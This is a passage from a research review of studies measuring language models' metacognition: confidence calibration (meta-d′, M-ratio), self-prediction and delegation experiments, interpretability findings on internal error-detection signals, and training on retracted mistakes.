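An ideal observer would rate its confidence using all the information behind its answer, as in Fleming and Daw's first-order model. With fine-grained ratings and no bias towards either answer, its AUROC would be about 0.66 at a d′ of 1, 0.80 at a d′ of 2 and 0.90 at a d′ of 3. Since the observer uses all its information in each case, the rise comes entirely from skill at the task.

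Meta-d′ removes this effect by working backwards from the confidence ratings. It is the d′ that an ideal observer would need in order to produce them. Dividing it by the actual d′ gives a measure of efficiency:

M-ratio = meta-d′ ÷ d′

A model with a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of 1.5 has an M-ratio of 0.75, so some of the information behind its answers did not reach its ratings. A ratio above 1 means the ratings draw on information that the answers did not use, which would be good evidence for a second-order account. A ratio below 1 is harder to interpret because it fits a first-order account in which some information is lost, but a poor independent evaluation could also produce it.

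Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, applied these measures to three models. The models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, whether it came from speech or writing, and whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5 on at least 10,000 sentences per task.

| Task | Model | d′ | M-ratio | AUROC |
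|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | GPT-5 | 3.24 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 3.24 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| | Mistral Medium | 3.27 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Speech or writing | GPT-5 | 2.31 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 2.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |
| | Mistral Medium | 2.30 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| Deleted "the" | GPT-5 | 2.84 | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 1.26 | 0.71 | 0.57 |
| | Mistral Medium | 1.24 | 0.69 | 0.55 |

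AUROC closely followed d′ (rank correlation 0.9), so comparing AUROCs can be misleading when tasks differ in difficulty. DeepSeek has a higher AUROC on positive and negative sentences than Mistral has on speech and writing, but Mistral's M-ratio is higher. All nine M-ratios are below 1, so these ratings show no sign of drawing on information beyond what produced the answers.

In an earlier study, *Decoupling Metacognition from Cognition* (2025), Wang and colleagues turned multiple-choice questions into two-choice ones and calculated a similar ratio. Liu and colleagues cite it among several studies that found that larger models judge their own answers better. They add that this trend is based on few data points, from models that were either very small or of undisclosed size.

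The rating scale also affects the results. According to Liu and colleagues' summary of *Rescaling confidence* (2026), over 75% of ratings on a scale of 0 to 100 fell on three numbers, and a scale of 0 to 20 consistently gave higher efficiency. A model's ratings may therefore lack some information because of how the experimenter asked for them.

### Predicting success and learning from failure

Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that language models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. They called the predicted probability P(IK), for "probability that I know", as *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) recounts. Later studies examined whether models could make such predictions about longer tasks and improve their predictions with experience.

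Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, had Llama, GPT and Claude models estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python tasks without attempting it, then tested whether the models could solve it. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. Newer and larger models were not generally better at this, and only the Claude models showed a trend towards improvement.

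In a second experiment, each model received nine job offers in a row. It could decline a job, or accept it and earn $1 for success or lose $1 for failure. Each model could solve half of the jobs, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average. By the fifth offer, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had learned from its failures to accept only about half, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its behaviour, and its profits stayed near zero. Sonnet had become more cautious, but its AUROC did not improve, meaning it was no better at telling which jobs it could do.

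The choice of tasks also limits what this experiment shows about self-knowledge. For most of the models, the researchers used tasks that every model in the study had solved or that every model had failed. A model could therefore do well by recognising which tasks are hard for language models in general, without knowing anything about its own abilities.

Barkan and colleagues then gave ten models real software faults to fix, with up to 70 actions per fault, and asked for a new estimate after each action. Only four of the ten judged their success significantly better after finishing than after the first action, even though they then had a finished solution to inspect, which should help if checking is easier than solving. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although several recovered some discrimination when asked to reflect on their submitted solution. Reasoning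 models did no better than the others. Barkan and colleagues had expected them to, because training in reasoning might encourage a model to notice when it is off course.

Cash and colleagues (2025) compared models with people on tasks that included trivia and interpreting hand-drawn pictures. Barkan and colleagues report that the models told their right answers from their wrong ones about as well as people did, or better. But according to Liu and colleagues, the models struggled to adjust their confidence based on how they had done, while people did not. Evidently, a model can rank its answers well without learning how often it is right overall.

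### Acting on confidence

Models learn how people express doubt from human text, so a model may say "I'm fairly sure" without using any signal about its answer. In *Metacognition and Self-Modeling in LLMs*, Ackerman therefore uses two games that test what a model does rather than what it says about its confidence. In the Delegate Game, a model first answers a set of questions alone. It then sees the questions again and decides whether to answer each one or pass it to a teammate whose ability it has seen. A model that can identify the questions it finds hard can raise the team's score by delegating them.

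Eight of 11 models raised the score on GPQA, the graduate-level science questions, but only two did so on short factual questions. The score also depends on how readily a model delegates, so Ackerman calculated the correlation between whether a model chose to answer each question and whether it had been right on that question when it answered alone. For most models, this correlation was better than chance on both kinds of question. The highest was 0.32, where 1 would be perfect self-knowledge, and some of it may come from surface cues such as question length.

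The Second Chance Game tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. The model sees a question it has answered before, but not the answer it gave. The experimenter says that the answer was wrong and asks for a different one, so the model has to work out what it would have said. In a control condition, the experimenter says only that the answer was lost in transmission. Several models changed their answers more often when told they had been wrong. Ackerman suggested that all but one might be using some other strategy. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Grok-3, for instance, spread their probabilities over more options, as if choosing more randomly. The full paper, *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), concludes more positively that some of the results are hard to explain unless the models can anticipate their answers.

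These games are evidence that models can use a confidence signal, but the signal may be first-order. The paper reports that uncertainty in a model's original token probabilities helped predict what it delegated, which we would expect if the model relied on the strength of its answer.

Servajean and Servajean studied control differently, by warning models that one of the two possible answers carried a high risk. GPT-5 became more reluctant to give the risky answer in all three tasks, as did the other two models in most cases. Switching answers at random would have lowered both accuracy and d′. In most comparisons d′ did not clearly change, which suggests that the models mainly switched answers they were unsure of. GPT-5 was a partial exception, as its d′ differed by up to 41% between warnings.

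In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), eight models answered questions and rated their confidence. Later, each model saw its answer again and decided whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". The ratings predicted this decision better than they predicted whether the answer was right, by an average of 0.16 AUROC across 46 combinations of models, questions and prompts.

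This difference alone would not show that the ratings contain more than an estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer rated below some threshold, the ratings will predict its decisions almost perfectly, however poorly they predict whether the answers are right. For the four non-reasoning models, Kumaran therefore removed the part of the ratings explained by the probability of the chosen answer. The remainder still predicted whether the model would stand by its answer (median AUROC 0.64), but predicted whether the answer was right no better than chance (0.49).

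For those models, the result counts against a pure first-order account of stated confidence, because the ratings contain something that the answer's probability does not. But it offers little support for Claim 1, because the extra part reflects willingness to commit and gives no useful information about errors. The four reasoning models' ratings predicted correctness better than the answer's probability in four of seven comparisons, but this result is harder to interpret because the probability of a single word misses most of the uncertainty in a long chain of reasoning.

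### Admitting an error and fixing it

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *FINAL Bench*, gave nine models expert-level tasks, each with a hidden trap such as a misleading starting figure. They scored the responses on five scales, including "metacognitive accuracy", which covers admitting possible error, and "error recovery", which covers detecting and correcting it. The benchmark's page, *World's First Functional Metacognition Benchmark*, reports averages of 0.694 for admitting possible error and 0.302 for recovery. Kim and colleagues conclude that models can acknowledge that they might be wrong but cannot fix their mistakes.

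GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro assigned the scores, and all three were also among the nine models tested. They did not obviously favour themselves, since Claude Opus 4.6 came last and Kimi K2.5, which was not a judge, came first. Human annotators agreed closely with the judges on a sample of 20 tasks, which suggests that people and models apply the scales in the same way. But this agreement doesn't show that 0.694 on one scale means more than 0.302 on the other.

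The two scales are not comparable. A model can express doubt in any response, but it can recover from an error only after making one, so a model that avoided the trap from the start would have had nothing to recover from. In the main condition, each model responded once, without being asked to review its work. Almost 80% of the responses received a recovery score of 0.25, the lowest the judges gave, as we would expect if most contained no visible correction.

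A second condition, in which Kim and colleagues told the models to look for errors and then revise, supports this reading. The average recovery score rose from 0.302 to 0.835. Final correctness, scored separately from 0 to 1, contributed less than 1% of the overall gain, so it may have risen by less than 0.01. The models therefore displayed much more correction without producing noticeably more correct answers. The recovery scale seems to reward the appearance of checking, which the models had just been told to do.

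FINAL Bench also advertises 100 tasks, but the captions to its main figures describe results from 30. The gap it reports between models' admitting errors and fixing them is therefore weak evidence that their control is worse than their monitoring. A better test would find cases where a model named a specific error in its own answer and count how often it left that error in place.

### Evidence for a distinct capability

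If judging one's own answers is a distinct capability (Claim 1), measurements should show that equally accurate models differ in how well they judge their answers, that a model that judges well in one domain tends to judge well in others, and that some training changes judgement without changing accuracy, or the reverse.

Equally accurate models can differ in how well they judge their own answers. The three models Servajean and Servajean tested had nearly identical d′ on positive and negative sentences, but their M-ratios ranged from 0.69 to 0.90. Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, tested 12 leading models and 460 people on a benchmark called MetaLoop. It found that accuracy did not predict metacognitive ability and highly accurate models often approved their own errors.

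Cacioli (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, found a similar pattern in 224,000 answers to factual questions by four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions were open-ended, so d′ was not defined. Cacioli instead calculated the share of the uncertainty about an answer's correctness that the confidence score removes:

information ratio = I(correct; confidence) ÷ H(correct)

H is the uncertainty before we see the confidence score, and I is how much the score reduces it. In the worked example, Model A scores 0 and Model B scores about 0.30. The four models Cacioli tested scored between 0.15 and 0.30 on one set of trivia questions. The least accurate model had the most informative confidence on that set, but on a second set, accuracy and informativeness had no rank correlation.

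An earlier version of the study reported a perfect inverse relationship. Cacioli withdrew that finding after discovering that the automatic scoring had missed 53% of one model's correct answers. Cacioli also dropped the first version's M-ratios because the measure does not suit open-ended questions. Liu and colleagues' survey still reports some of these earlier results, including the claim that AUROC and M-ratio rank the models in opposite orders. In the corrected data, AUROC and the information ratio rank them identically.

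Cacioli's results also show that such differences are not enough to establish Claim 1. The study's confidence score was the average log-probability that the model gave to the words of its own answer, so it was first-order by definition. Its quality still varied between models in a way that accuracy did not predict. Some models' probabilities are better indicators of whether an answer is correct than others', and no separate checking process is needed to explain that.

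There is less evidence on whether good judgement carries over between domains. Across Servajean and Servajean's three tasks, GPT-5's M-ratio stayed between 0.83 and 0.87 and DeepSeek's between 0.65 and 0.71, but Mistral's ranged from 0.69 to 0.90. Cacioli stresses that informativeness depends on the subject, and found it lowest in science and technology for all four models. But the ranking of the models was fairly stable. Gemma-2 came last in all six subjects, and the two Llama models took the top two places in five. In Ackerman's Delegate Game, five models showed significant self-knowledge on all four sets of questions.

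These patterns are consistent with a general ability to judge answers, but three or four models are too few to show that one exists, and Cacioli's subject areas were all trivia. Liu and colleagues know of no study that has tested whether a model uses the same mechanism to judge its answers in different domains.

Some evidence suggests that training can affect judgement and accuracy differently. According to Liu and colleagues' summary, Sha and colleagues found that long reasoning improved models' performance but made them worse at assessing their own answers. Training small models on the reasoning of larger ones also weakened the small models' self-assessment. The tasks all involved manipulating digits, so the results may not generalise. The models' judgement may also have stayed the same, if the errors that remained after long reasoning were harder to spot, as the stronger solvers' mistakes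 were in Song and colleagues' study.

In Cacioli's data, training Llama 3 to follow instructions had no consistent effect on how well it judged its own answers. On the first set of questions, the instruction-trained version was more accurate than the base version (58% against 48%), but its confidence was less informative (0.26 against 0.30). On the second set, its confidence was slightly more informative (0.16 against 0.15).

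Liu and colleagues report that Park and colleagues trained models to describe their own knowledge more accurately. That suggests judgement can be trained directly. Showing that judgement is separate from answering would require training one copy of a model to judge answers and another to produce them, then testing both copies on both skills.

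## Studies of the internal signals behind error detection

A confidence rating alone can't show whether a model evaluated its answer separately, because two models can produce the same rating through different processes. Researchers who have a model's weights can look for an internal signal that an answer is wrong, then test whether the model's verdict depends on that signal. Such tests bear most directly on Claim 1, because a separate checking process should leave different traces from the process that produced the answer.

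### Reading a signal and testing whether the model uses it

A language model passes each token of text through a stack of layers. Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, has 62 layers and represents each token by 5,376 activations, which every layer adjusts. Components called attention heads carry information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the activations at a token can't depend on the text after it.

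A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. Researchers train the weights on examples, such as the activations after 1,000 right answers and 1,000 wrong ones. If the total separates new right answers from new wrong ones, the activations contain information about correctness.

A probe may predict a model's errors from internal information that the model doesn't use. If long questions tend to be hard, for example, a probe could predict errors from traces of the question's length, even if length played no part in how the model judged its answer.

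Activation patching tests whether information in a model's activations affects its behaviour. Researchers run the model on a normal prompt and save its activations, then run it on a corrupted version that changes its behaviour. They then repeat the corrupted run but restore the saved activations at one place. If the original behaviour returns, that place carries enough information to produce it.

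In ablation, by contrast, researchers overwrite the activations at one place in an otherwise normal run, often with an average over many prompts. If the behaviour breaks down, it depended on something there. If nothing changes, either the model did not use that place or it had the same information elsewhere.

### Checking a sum by comparing digits

*The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) traced how four models of 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters check solutions to simple addition problems, such as how many apples Jane has if she starts with five and gets eight more. Each solution gave an equation and then a final answer, and the model had to immediately label it valid or invalid. The researchers put a wrong total, always another number from 10 to 19, in the equation, the final answer or both. They counted a success only if the model rejected the faulty solution and accepted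 a correct version of it.

| Model | Wrong total in the equation only | Wrong total in the final answer only | Same wrong total in both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 61% | 59% | 12% |
| Qwen-2.5-Math-1.5B | 99% | 99% | 3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 88% | 86% | 12% |
| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 90% | 89% | 41% |

The models usually rejected "5 + 8 = 13. Thus, Jane has 16 apples" but usually accepted "5 + 8 = 16. Thus, Jane has 16 apples". The specialist mathematics model was the best at catching the first kind of error and the worst at catching the second.

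To find out why, Bertolazzi and colleagues used a fast approximation of patching to score how much each connection inside a model affected its verdict. Fewer than 0.1% of the connections were enough to reproduce the verdicts. They included attention heads in the lower and middle layers that the researchers call consistency heads. At the final answer, a typical consistency head attends strongly to digits in the equation that match and weakly to digits that differ. It compares the two written numbers without checking what 5 + 8 equals, so it treats them as a match when both are 16.

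The researchers then tested whether the verdict depends on these heads. They took solutions with the same wrong total in both places and replaced the attention patterns of two to six heads with patterns from solutions in which only the equation was wrong. All four models then rejected many more of the faulty solutions. However, the researchers also multiplied the new patterns by more than three, so the heads may have less influence in normal use. The patch only made matching numbers register as a mismatch and did not give the models a better check.

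When Bertolazzi and colleagues cut the solution off at the equals sign, all four models supplied the right total every time. But probes could read that total reliably only in the later layers, after the consistency heads had compared the digits. The models seem to compute the total too late for the check to use it. Phi-3-Mini fits this explanation, because probes could partly read the total in its middle layers and it caught the most matching errors. Qwen-2.5-Math fits less well, because it caught the fewest even though one of the paper's captions reports moderate probe accuracy in its middle layers too.

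The researchers next made the result available in an earlier layer. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, they took the activations from layer 22 at the first digit of the stated total and added them to layer 1 at the second digit. The model predicts the second digit while processing the first, so its later layers already contain the correct second digit at that point. Accuracy on matching errors rose by about 81 percentage points, which would take it from 12% to roughly 93%. Accuracy on errors in the equation alone hardly fell. The same change helped two of the other models a great deal and Llama only modestly.

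This is evidence against Claim 3's explanation that a check fails because the model lacks understanding. The models had the knowledge they needed, but it did not reach the check in time. This result also suggests why writing out a check can help. Every word a model writes goes back in at the first layer, so a model that works out 5 + 8 again in writing gives its early layers the right total. The models in this study had no chance to write out their checks.

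The result may not extend far beyond the experiment, which covered only single-digit addition and planted errors. The approximate form of patching can also miss relevant connections.

### A confidence signal stored after the answer

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) found a more informative signal in a larger model, Gemma 3 27B. The model gave short answers to trivia questions and rated its confidence on a scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The researchers asked whether it calculates the rating only when it reaches the request for one, or stores a judgement as soon as the answer is complete.

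The researchers studied the activations at the line break right after the answer, which can reflect the question and the answer but not the later request for a confidence rating. Pushing these activations towards a high-confidence or low-confidence pattern moved the rating in the same direction, most strongly at layers 21 to 25. The same change one token later had no effect. When the researchers replaced the line-break activations for a high-confidence question with those from a low-confidence question, the rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Swaps between two high-confidence questions had much less effect. The line-break activations therefore carry some information about confidence, as well as any about the answer's content.

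To rule out that the model made a fresh calculation when it gave the rating, the researchers blocked the token just before the rating from attending to the question and answer. This changed about 10% of the ratings, no more than a control did. Blocking the same token from attending to the line break changed about 21% when the prompt was short. It made no difference with a longer prompt, perhaps because the signal had spread through the text in between.

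Kumaran and colleagues argue that the signal is second-order. Together, six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's words explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while activations at the line break explained 38%. Changing the activations just before the answer, where Gemma generates its first word, did not affect stated confidence.

That is good evidence that stated confidence carries information beyond word probabilities. But stated confidence was slightly worse than average word probability at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75). The extra information may therefore concern something other than correctness, such as willingness to stand by an answer, which Kumaran's separate study of reported confidence also suggests.

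### From confidence to error detection

Kumaran and colleagues applied Fleming and Daw's framework to language models and tested whether the same signal supports error detection. Gemma answered 7,227 trivia questions, always choosing its most probable next word. It was then given each answer again and judged it correct or incorrect with a single letter. Finally, it answered each question a second time.

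Gemma endorsed 98% of its right answers and 68% of its wrong ones. Its accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2% after self-correction. The reported significance test implies that it fixed roughly 310 of about 1,770 wrong answers and changed roughly 40 of about 5,460 right ones to wrong.

Kumaran and colleagues argue that the gain can't be luck, because Gemma never chose words at random. However, the first prompt forbade reasoning and typically produced answers of one to three tokens, while the second answers were usually longer and often contained reasoning. Some of the gain may therefore come from better conditions on the second attempt. To avoid this problem, Kamoi and colleagues require the first answer to be the best the model can produce.

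The evidence about the internal signal does not depend on that gain. The researchers trained probes on activations at the line break and compared them with the best combination of outward measures, including stated confidence and word probabilities. The table gives the AUROC for each prediction.

| What the researchers predicted | Outward measures | Activations at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Whether Gemma would endorse an answer | 0.908 | 0.986 |
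| Whether Gemma would endorse a wrong answer | 0.715 | 0.958 |
| Whether Gemma would change a wrong answer | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Whether a changed wrong answer would become right | 0.475 | 0.614 |

The first two rows show that Gemma's verdict is largely settled at the line break, before the model reaches the request to verify. They do not show that the signal is accurate, because a probe can predict a verdict almost perfectly even when the verdict is wrong. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with the strength of Gemma's verdict, but only at 0.46 with whether the answer was right.

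The last row concerns the 856 wrong answers that Gemma changed, about a third of which became right. Stated confidence did not predict which revisions would succeed (0.524), and the probe predicted this only weakly (0.614). Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the signal encodes whether the model has the knowledge to fix its error. The probe's score is weak support for that conclusion, because a classifier given only the wording and length of questions and answers reached 0.585 at predicting whether second answers were right, though possibly on a wider set of questions.

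The result was somewhat stronger in Qwen 2.5 7B (0.679) and much stronger (0.862) when Gemma had to say whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. The researchers analysed only cases in which Gemma had first answered "neither". That left two labels to choose from, so a successful revision on this task is quite different from recalling a missed fact.

The researchers then used patching on 1,000 questions. Gemma's d′ for telling its right answers from its wrong ones fell from 1.17 to 0.09 when they replaced the answer with an average. Restoring the original activations at the line break, at layer 30, raised d′ to 0.89, recovering 74% of the loss. Probes could also read the coming verdict at later positions, but restoring two of those positions did not affect the verdict.

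In the ablation experiments, overwriting the line break alone changed d′ by at most 0.06 at any layer. Overwriting the last token of the answer lowered d′ to −0.21 at layer 22. At layer 27, d′ was 0.82 with only that token overwritten and 0.31 with the line break overwritten as well. Kumaran and colleagues infer that both positions carry the evaluation, so the line break is not necessary in Gemma as long as the last answer token is intact.

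That is plausible, but the line break may also hold a copy of the answer, in which case restoring it could help just by giving later layers an answer to judge. The swap experiment is evidence against this explanation for confidence ratings, but the researchers report no similar swap for verdicts.

### Why one check looks shallow and the other informative

In both lines of research, checking is partly separate from producing an answer. In the small models, the connections used to check a sum lie mostly in earlier layers than those used to calculate it. In Gemma, the signal behind the verdict contains more information than the probabilities used to select the answer. But Bertolazzi and colleagues found a check that compares digits, while Kumaran and colleagues describe one that evaluates how well an answer fits its question.

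Model size is probably only part of the explanation. Gemma has at least seven times as many parameters as any of the models that judged sums, but Qwen 2.5 7B, which is only about twice the size of Phi-3-Mini, reproduced Gemma's main results. Qwen also endorsed a smaller share of its wrong answers (50%) than Gemma did.

The task may matter more. Gemma's signal also forms in the middle layers, so the two studies roughly agree on timing. Kumaran and colleagues cite earlier work showing that models retrieve facts about a subject in their early layers. A check in the middle layers could use those facts, but not a sum that the model finishes later. If so, the same kind of check would be more informative about trivia than about arithmetic. Researchers could test this by giving Gemma solutions with matching errors and recording the signal at the line break.

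Differences in method also make the results look further apart than they are. Bertolazzi and colleagues designed errors that comparing digits would not catch, and measured how often the model's verdict was right. Kumaran and colleagues mostly measured how well activations predicted the verdict, whether or not it was right. Gemma still missed 68% of its own errors, so a more informative signal did not make it a reliable checker.

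Even Gemma's signal may be fairly superficial, since a general sense of plausibility would produce the same pattern of results. Kumaran and colleagues had GPT-4o write three kinds of wrong answer to 1,929 of the questions and presented them to Gemma as someone else's. Gemma accepted 31% of the plausible answers, 11% of the clearly wrong ones and 2% of those from an unrelated subject. On the same questions, it accepted 59% of its own wrong answers. This higher rate does not necessarily show favouritism. Gemma had answered most of the questions correctly, so it often knew a better answer than GPT-4o's, but its own wrong answers came only from the questions it had missed.

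### Signals inside reasoning models

A reasoning model often reaches several provisional answers before it settles on one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether the model's activations show which of these answers are right. They split long chains of reasoning wherever the model wrote words such as "wait" or "alternatively", then trained a probe on the activations at the end of each part that contained an answer.

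For a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 on MATH and 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe on an ordinary chat model of the same family and size did much worse, which suggests that training in long reasoning strengthens the signal. Larger models generally gave better results.

When Zhang and colleagues stopped the 8-billion-parameter model as soon as the probe estimated at least a 90% chance that an answer was right, the model used 19% fewer tokens and its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88.6%. A threshold of 85% saved 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy to 88.2%. Stopping after a fixed number of answers was clearly worse, with accuracy of about 82.5%, compared with 87.4% using the probe at the same token saving.

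Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model does not fully use what it encodes about correctness. In Nelson and Narens's terms, its monitoring would not fully inform its control. The evidence is indirect, because the researchers did not change the activations to see whether the model relied on them. Longer reasoning may also simply reflect training that rewarded right answers without penalizing extra words. Early stopping shortened the reasoning but did not correct any more errors.

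The probe could also partly predict, before the model had written an answer, whether it would be right. This early signal might reflect how hard the problem is or how well the reasoning has gone so far, since there is no finished answer yet to evaluate. Some of the signal after the answer may have the same source.

In *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) intervened on a model with 3 billion parameters that they had trained on CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Training rewarded right answers and made the model's reasoning very regular. For example, to make 28 from 20, 14 and 40, it tried one combination after another and marked each "not 28" or "this works".

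Of the model's 576 attention heads, 33 attended strongly to the target number when the model reached a correct solution. Disabling as few as three of them almost always made the model mark a correct solution as wrong and continue searching. The model could still produce correct solutions, so the damage affected checking much more than solving. This is the most direct internal evidence for Claim 1, though only for one narrow task. The experiment measured only failures to accept correct solutions, so the damaged model may have been rejecting every solution, whether correct or not.

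The heads in CountDown resemble consistency heads, since both compare numbers in the text. The comparison works well here because the model has already written out its result, but it still depends on the arithmetic being right. In Lee and colleagues' example, the model calculates 40 − 14 − 20 as −10 instead of 6. It correctly marks the attempt "not 28" and continues without flagging the arithmetic error.

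Lee and colleagues call this context-based verification because the target is in the text. They expect many tasks to need prior-based verification, which relies on general knowledge, but they did not study where it happens. Larger models may also have more than one way to check. Disabling 351 attention heads in a general reasoning model with 14 billion parameters usually made it reject a correct solution at first and then reverse that judgment.

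### Where backtracking comes from

Lee and colleagues' starting model already contained similar checking components. It could play CountDown before any special training when given five worked examples, and disabling its 33 heads again prevented it from recognising correct solutions at first. Disabling the set of three heads had less effect than in the trained model. They suggest that training strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

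Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, found something similar for backtracking, where a model abandons one line of reasoning for another. They collected 300 pieces of reasoning from a version of Llama-3.1-8B that DeepSeek had trained on R1's output. They ran the same text through the original Llama and averaged its activations from 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. They then subtracted its average activations elsewhere to get a direction that they could add to either model.

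Adding this direction to the reasoning model made it write "wait" and "hmm" much more often, but adding it to the original Llama had no such effect. Because the direction did not favour the word "wait" directly, it seems to represent something more abstract that the reasoning model has learned to act on. Ward and colleagues conclude that training put an existing representation to a new use.

It is unclear what the direction represents. It was active throughout the reasoning, sometimes without any backtracking, and the model sometimes backtracked when the direction was absent. Random noise also made the model write "wait" more often. Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model. They measured backtracking by counting words, so their experiment does not show that the extra backtracking occurred at real errors. They present the result as proof that such representations exist in base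 models, and the direction as only one component of the mechanism.

*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) takes this idea further by trying to rebuild reasoning models from their base models. The base model generates the text, while heuristics taken from the reasoning model determine which of the base model's existing abilities to activate and when. The share of the reasoning model's performance recovered this way differed sharply between models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, and models trained to imitate another model's reasoning. A single account of what training adds is therefore unlikely to fit both.

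*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) describes reasoning as movement between a small number of internal states. It finds that reasoning models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters have a richer pattern of states and transitions than their base models. Transplanting these dynamics into base models improved their performance on hard problems. The findings are compatible if training mostly reorganises abilities that a base model already has.

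For Claim 3, this means that a base model may fail to correct itself because it doesn't usually act on a relevant signal it has, rather than because it lacks the necessary representations. Tsui explained the blind spot for planted errors in the same way.

*Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models* (2026) studied models that reason through repeated internal steps instead of text, and found that they sometimes revise their answers. It counted a backtrack when the model favoured one answer for at least three steps in a row, later favoured another for at least three, and ended on the second. The model backtracked on 32% of multiple-choice questions. In 72% of backtracks, the abandoned answer was the wrong option most similar in meaning to the question, compared with 25% expected by chance. The model ended on the right answer in 52% of backtracks.

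The paper calls this directed error correction. But a model that starts with a rough guess and improves it with further processing would behave the same way, as in Fleming and Daw's post-decisional model, which requires no separate evaluation. Accuracy was 34% higher on questions where the model backtracked, but those may have been different kinds of questions, so the comparison can't show that backtracking caused the difference.

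### Separate parts and separate abilities

Even if checking uses separate internal components, it is not necessarily a separate ability, since addition and subtraction probably use partly different components too. The case for Claim 1 would be stronger if the same checking signal worked across subjects, but measuring confidence alone could not show this.

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether Gemma's internal error signals generalize by training probes on one task and applying them to another. A probe trained to predict Gemma's verdicts about pairs of sentences also predicted its verdicts about trivia, with an AUROC of 0.934. A probe trained on the trivia verdicts reached only 0.587 on the sentence pairs. Probes for whether a revision would succeed did not transfer in either direction. Gemma therefore seems to have a partly general signal that an answer is wrong, but what it encodes about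 fixing an error depends on the task.

Zhang and colleagues found a similar mixture in a reasoning model. A probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.80 on MATH, close to the 0.84 of a probe trained on MATH, but only 0.56 on logic puzzles. But a probe trained on the logic puzzles scored 0.81 on competition mathematics.

Kumaran and colleagues give another argument that Gemma's error signal is independent of what the model knows. They trained a second probe to predict how reliably Gemma could answer each question over 20 attempts, and its direction was almost perpendicular to that of the verdict probe (cosine similarity 0.007). But the verdict probes for trivia and sentence pairs were also far from parallel (0.13), and one of them still worked well on the other's task. The angle between two probes is therefore a poor guide to whether they pick up related information.

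The experiment that fed later activations back into earlier layers suggests a more modest version of Claim 1. The small models did arithmetic and checked it in different layers, but their checking improved greatly once the checking layers received the result of the arithmetic. Checking and solving can therefore use different mechanisms and still depend on the same knowledge, much as McIntosh and colleagues concluded about people solving puzzles.

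## Training experiments on self-correction

Researchers can also test how separate solving and checking are by training a model on one skill and measuring both. If training one skill leaves the other unchanged, the two are at least partly separate, as Claim 1 predicts. If a modest amount of training makes a model correct itself without teaching it more about the subject, the model probably lacked practice rather than understanding, which would undercut Claim 3.

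Training can raise the accuracy of revised answers just by improving the first answers, so an experiment has to report the accuracy of each. A failed attempt to train self-correction, such as Fronsdal's fine-tuning of LLaMA-2, is weaker evidence than a successful one, because other data or a longer run might have worked.

### Training on mistakes and retractions

Published text, like the polished training examples that Tsui examined, rarely shows a mistake followed by its correction. In *Physics of Language Models*, Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when training text contains many such corrections.

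They trained language models from scratch on computer-generated word problems about quantities such as the number of backpacks in a school. Each quantity depends on others, so the model has to work them out in a suitable order. The arithmetic is easy, and the usual mistake is to start on a quantity before calculating the ones it depends on. The training problems took up to 15 operations to solve, and the hardest test problems took 23.

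The researchers inserted mistakes into some training sets. At the start of each step, with a fixed probability, they named a quantity that the solver could not calculate yet, then added a marker retracting it. All the training sets had the same number of tokens. The table gives accuracy on the 23-operation problems.

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct solutions only | 77.7% |
| Retracted mistakes, 5% probability | 83.9% |
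| Retracted mistakes, 20% probability | 91.6% |
| Retracted mistakes, 50% probability | 93.6% |
| The same, but without training the model to write the mistakes themselves | 94.8% |
| Correct solutions only, then LoRA on 20% data | 63% to 79% |
| Correct solutions only, then full fine-tuning on 20% data | 88% |

Retractions take up space in the training data, so models trained on more retractions were trained on fewer problems. More exposure to the subject therefore can't explain the gain. The models also didn't learn to make many mistakes. After training at the 20% rate, they retracted fewer than 0.3 steps per problem on average.

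It is less clear that the gain came from correcting mistakes. The examples also show which steps come too early, which could help a model choose the right step initially. In another version, Ye and colleagues inserted a randomly chosen later step as the "mistake", although some of these steps were valid at that point. Accuracy still reached 91.0% at the 20% rate, but fell to 61% at the 50% rate. They suggest that this kind of data teaches a model not to skip steps, a skill that is as much a part of solving problems as of correcting mistakes.

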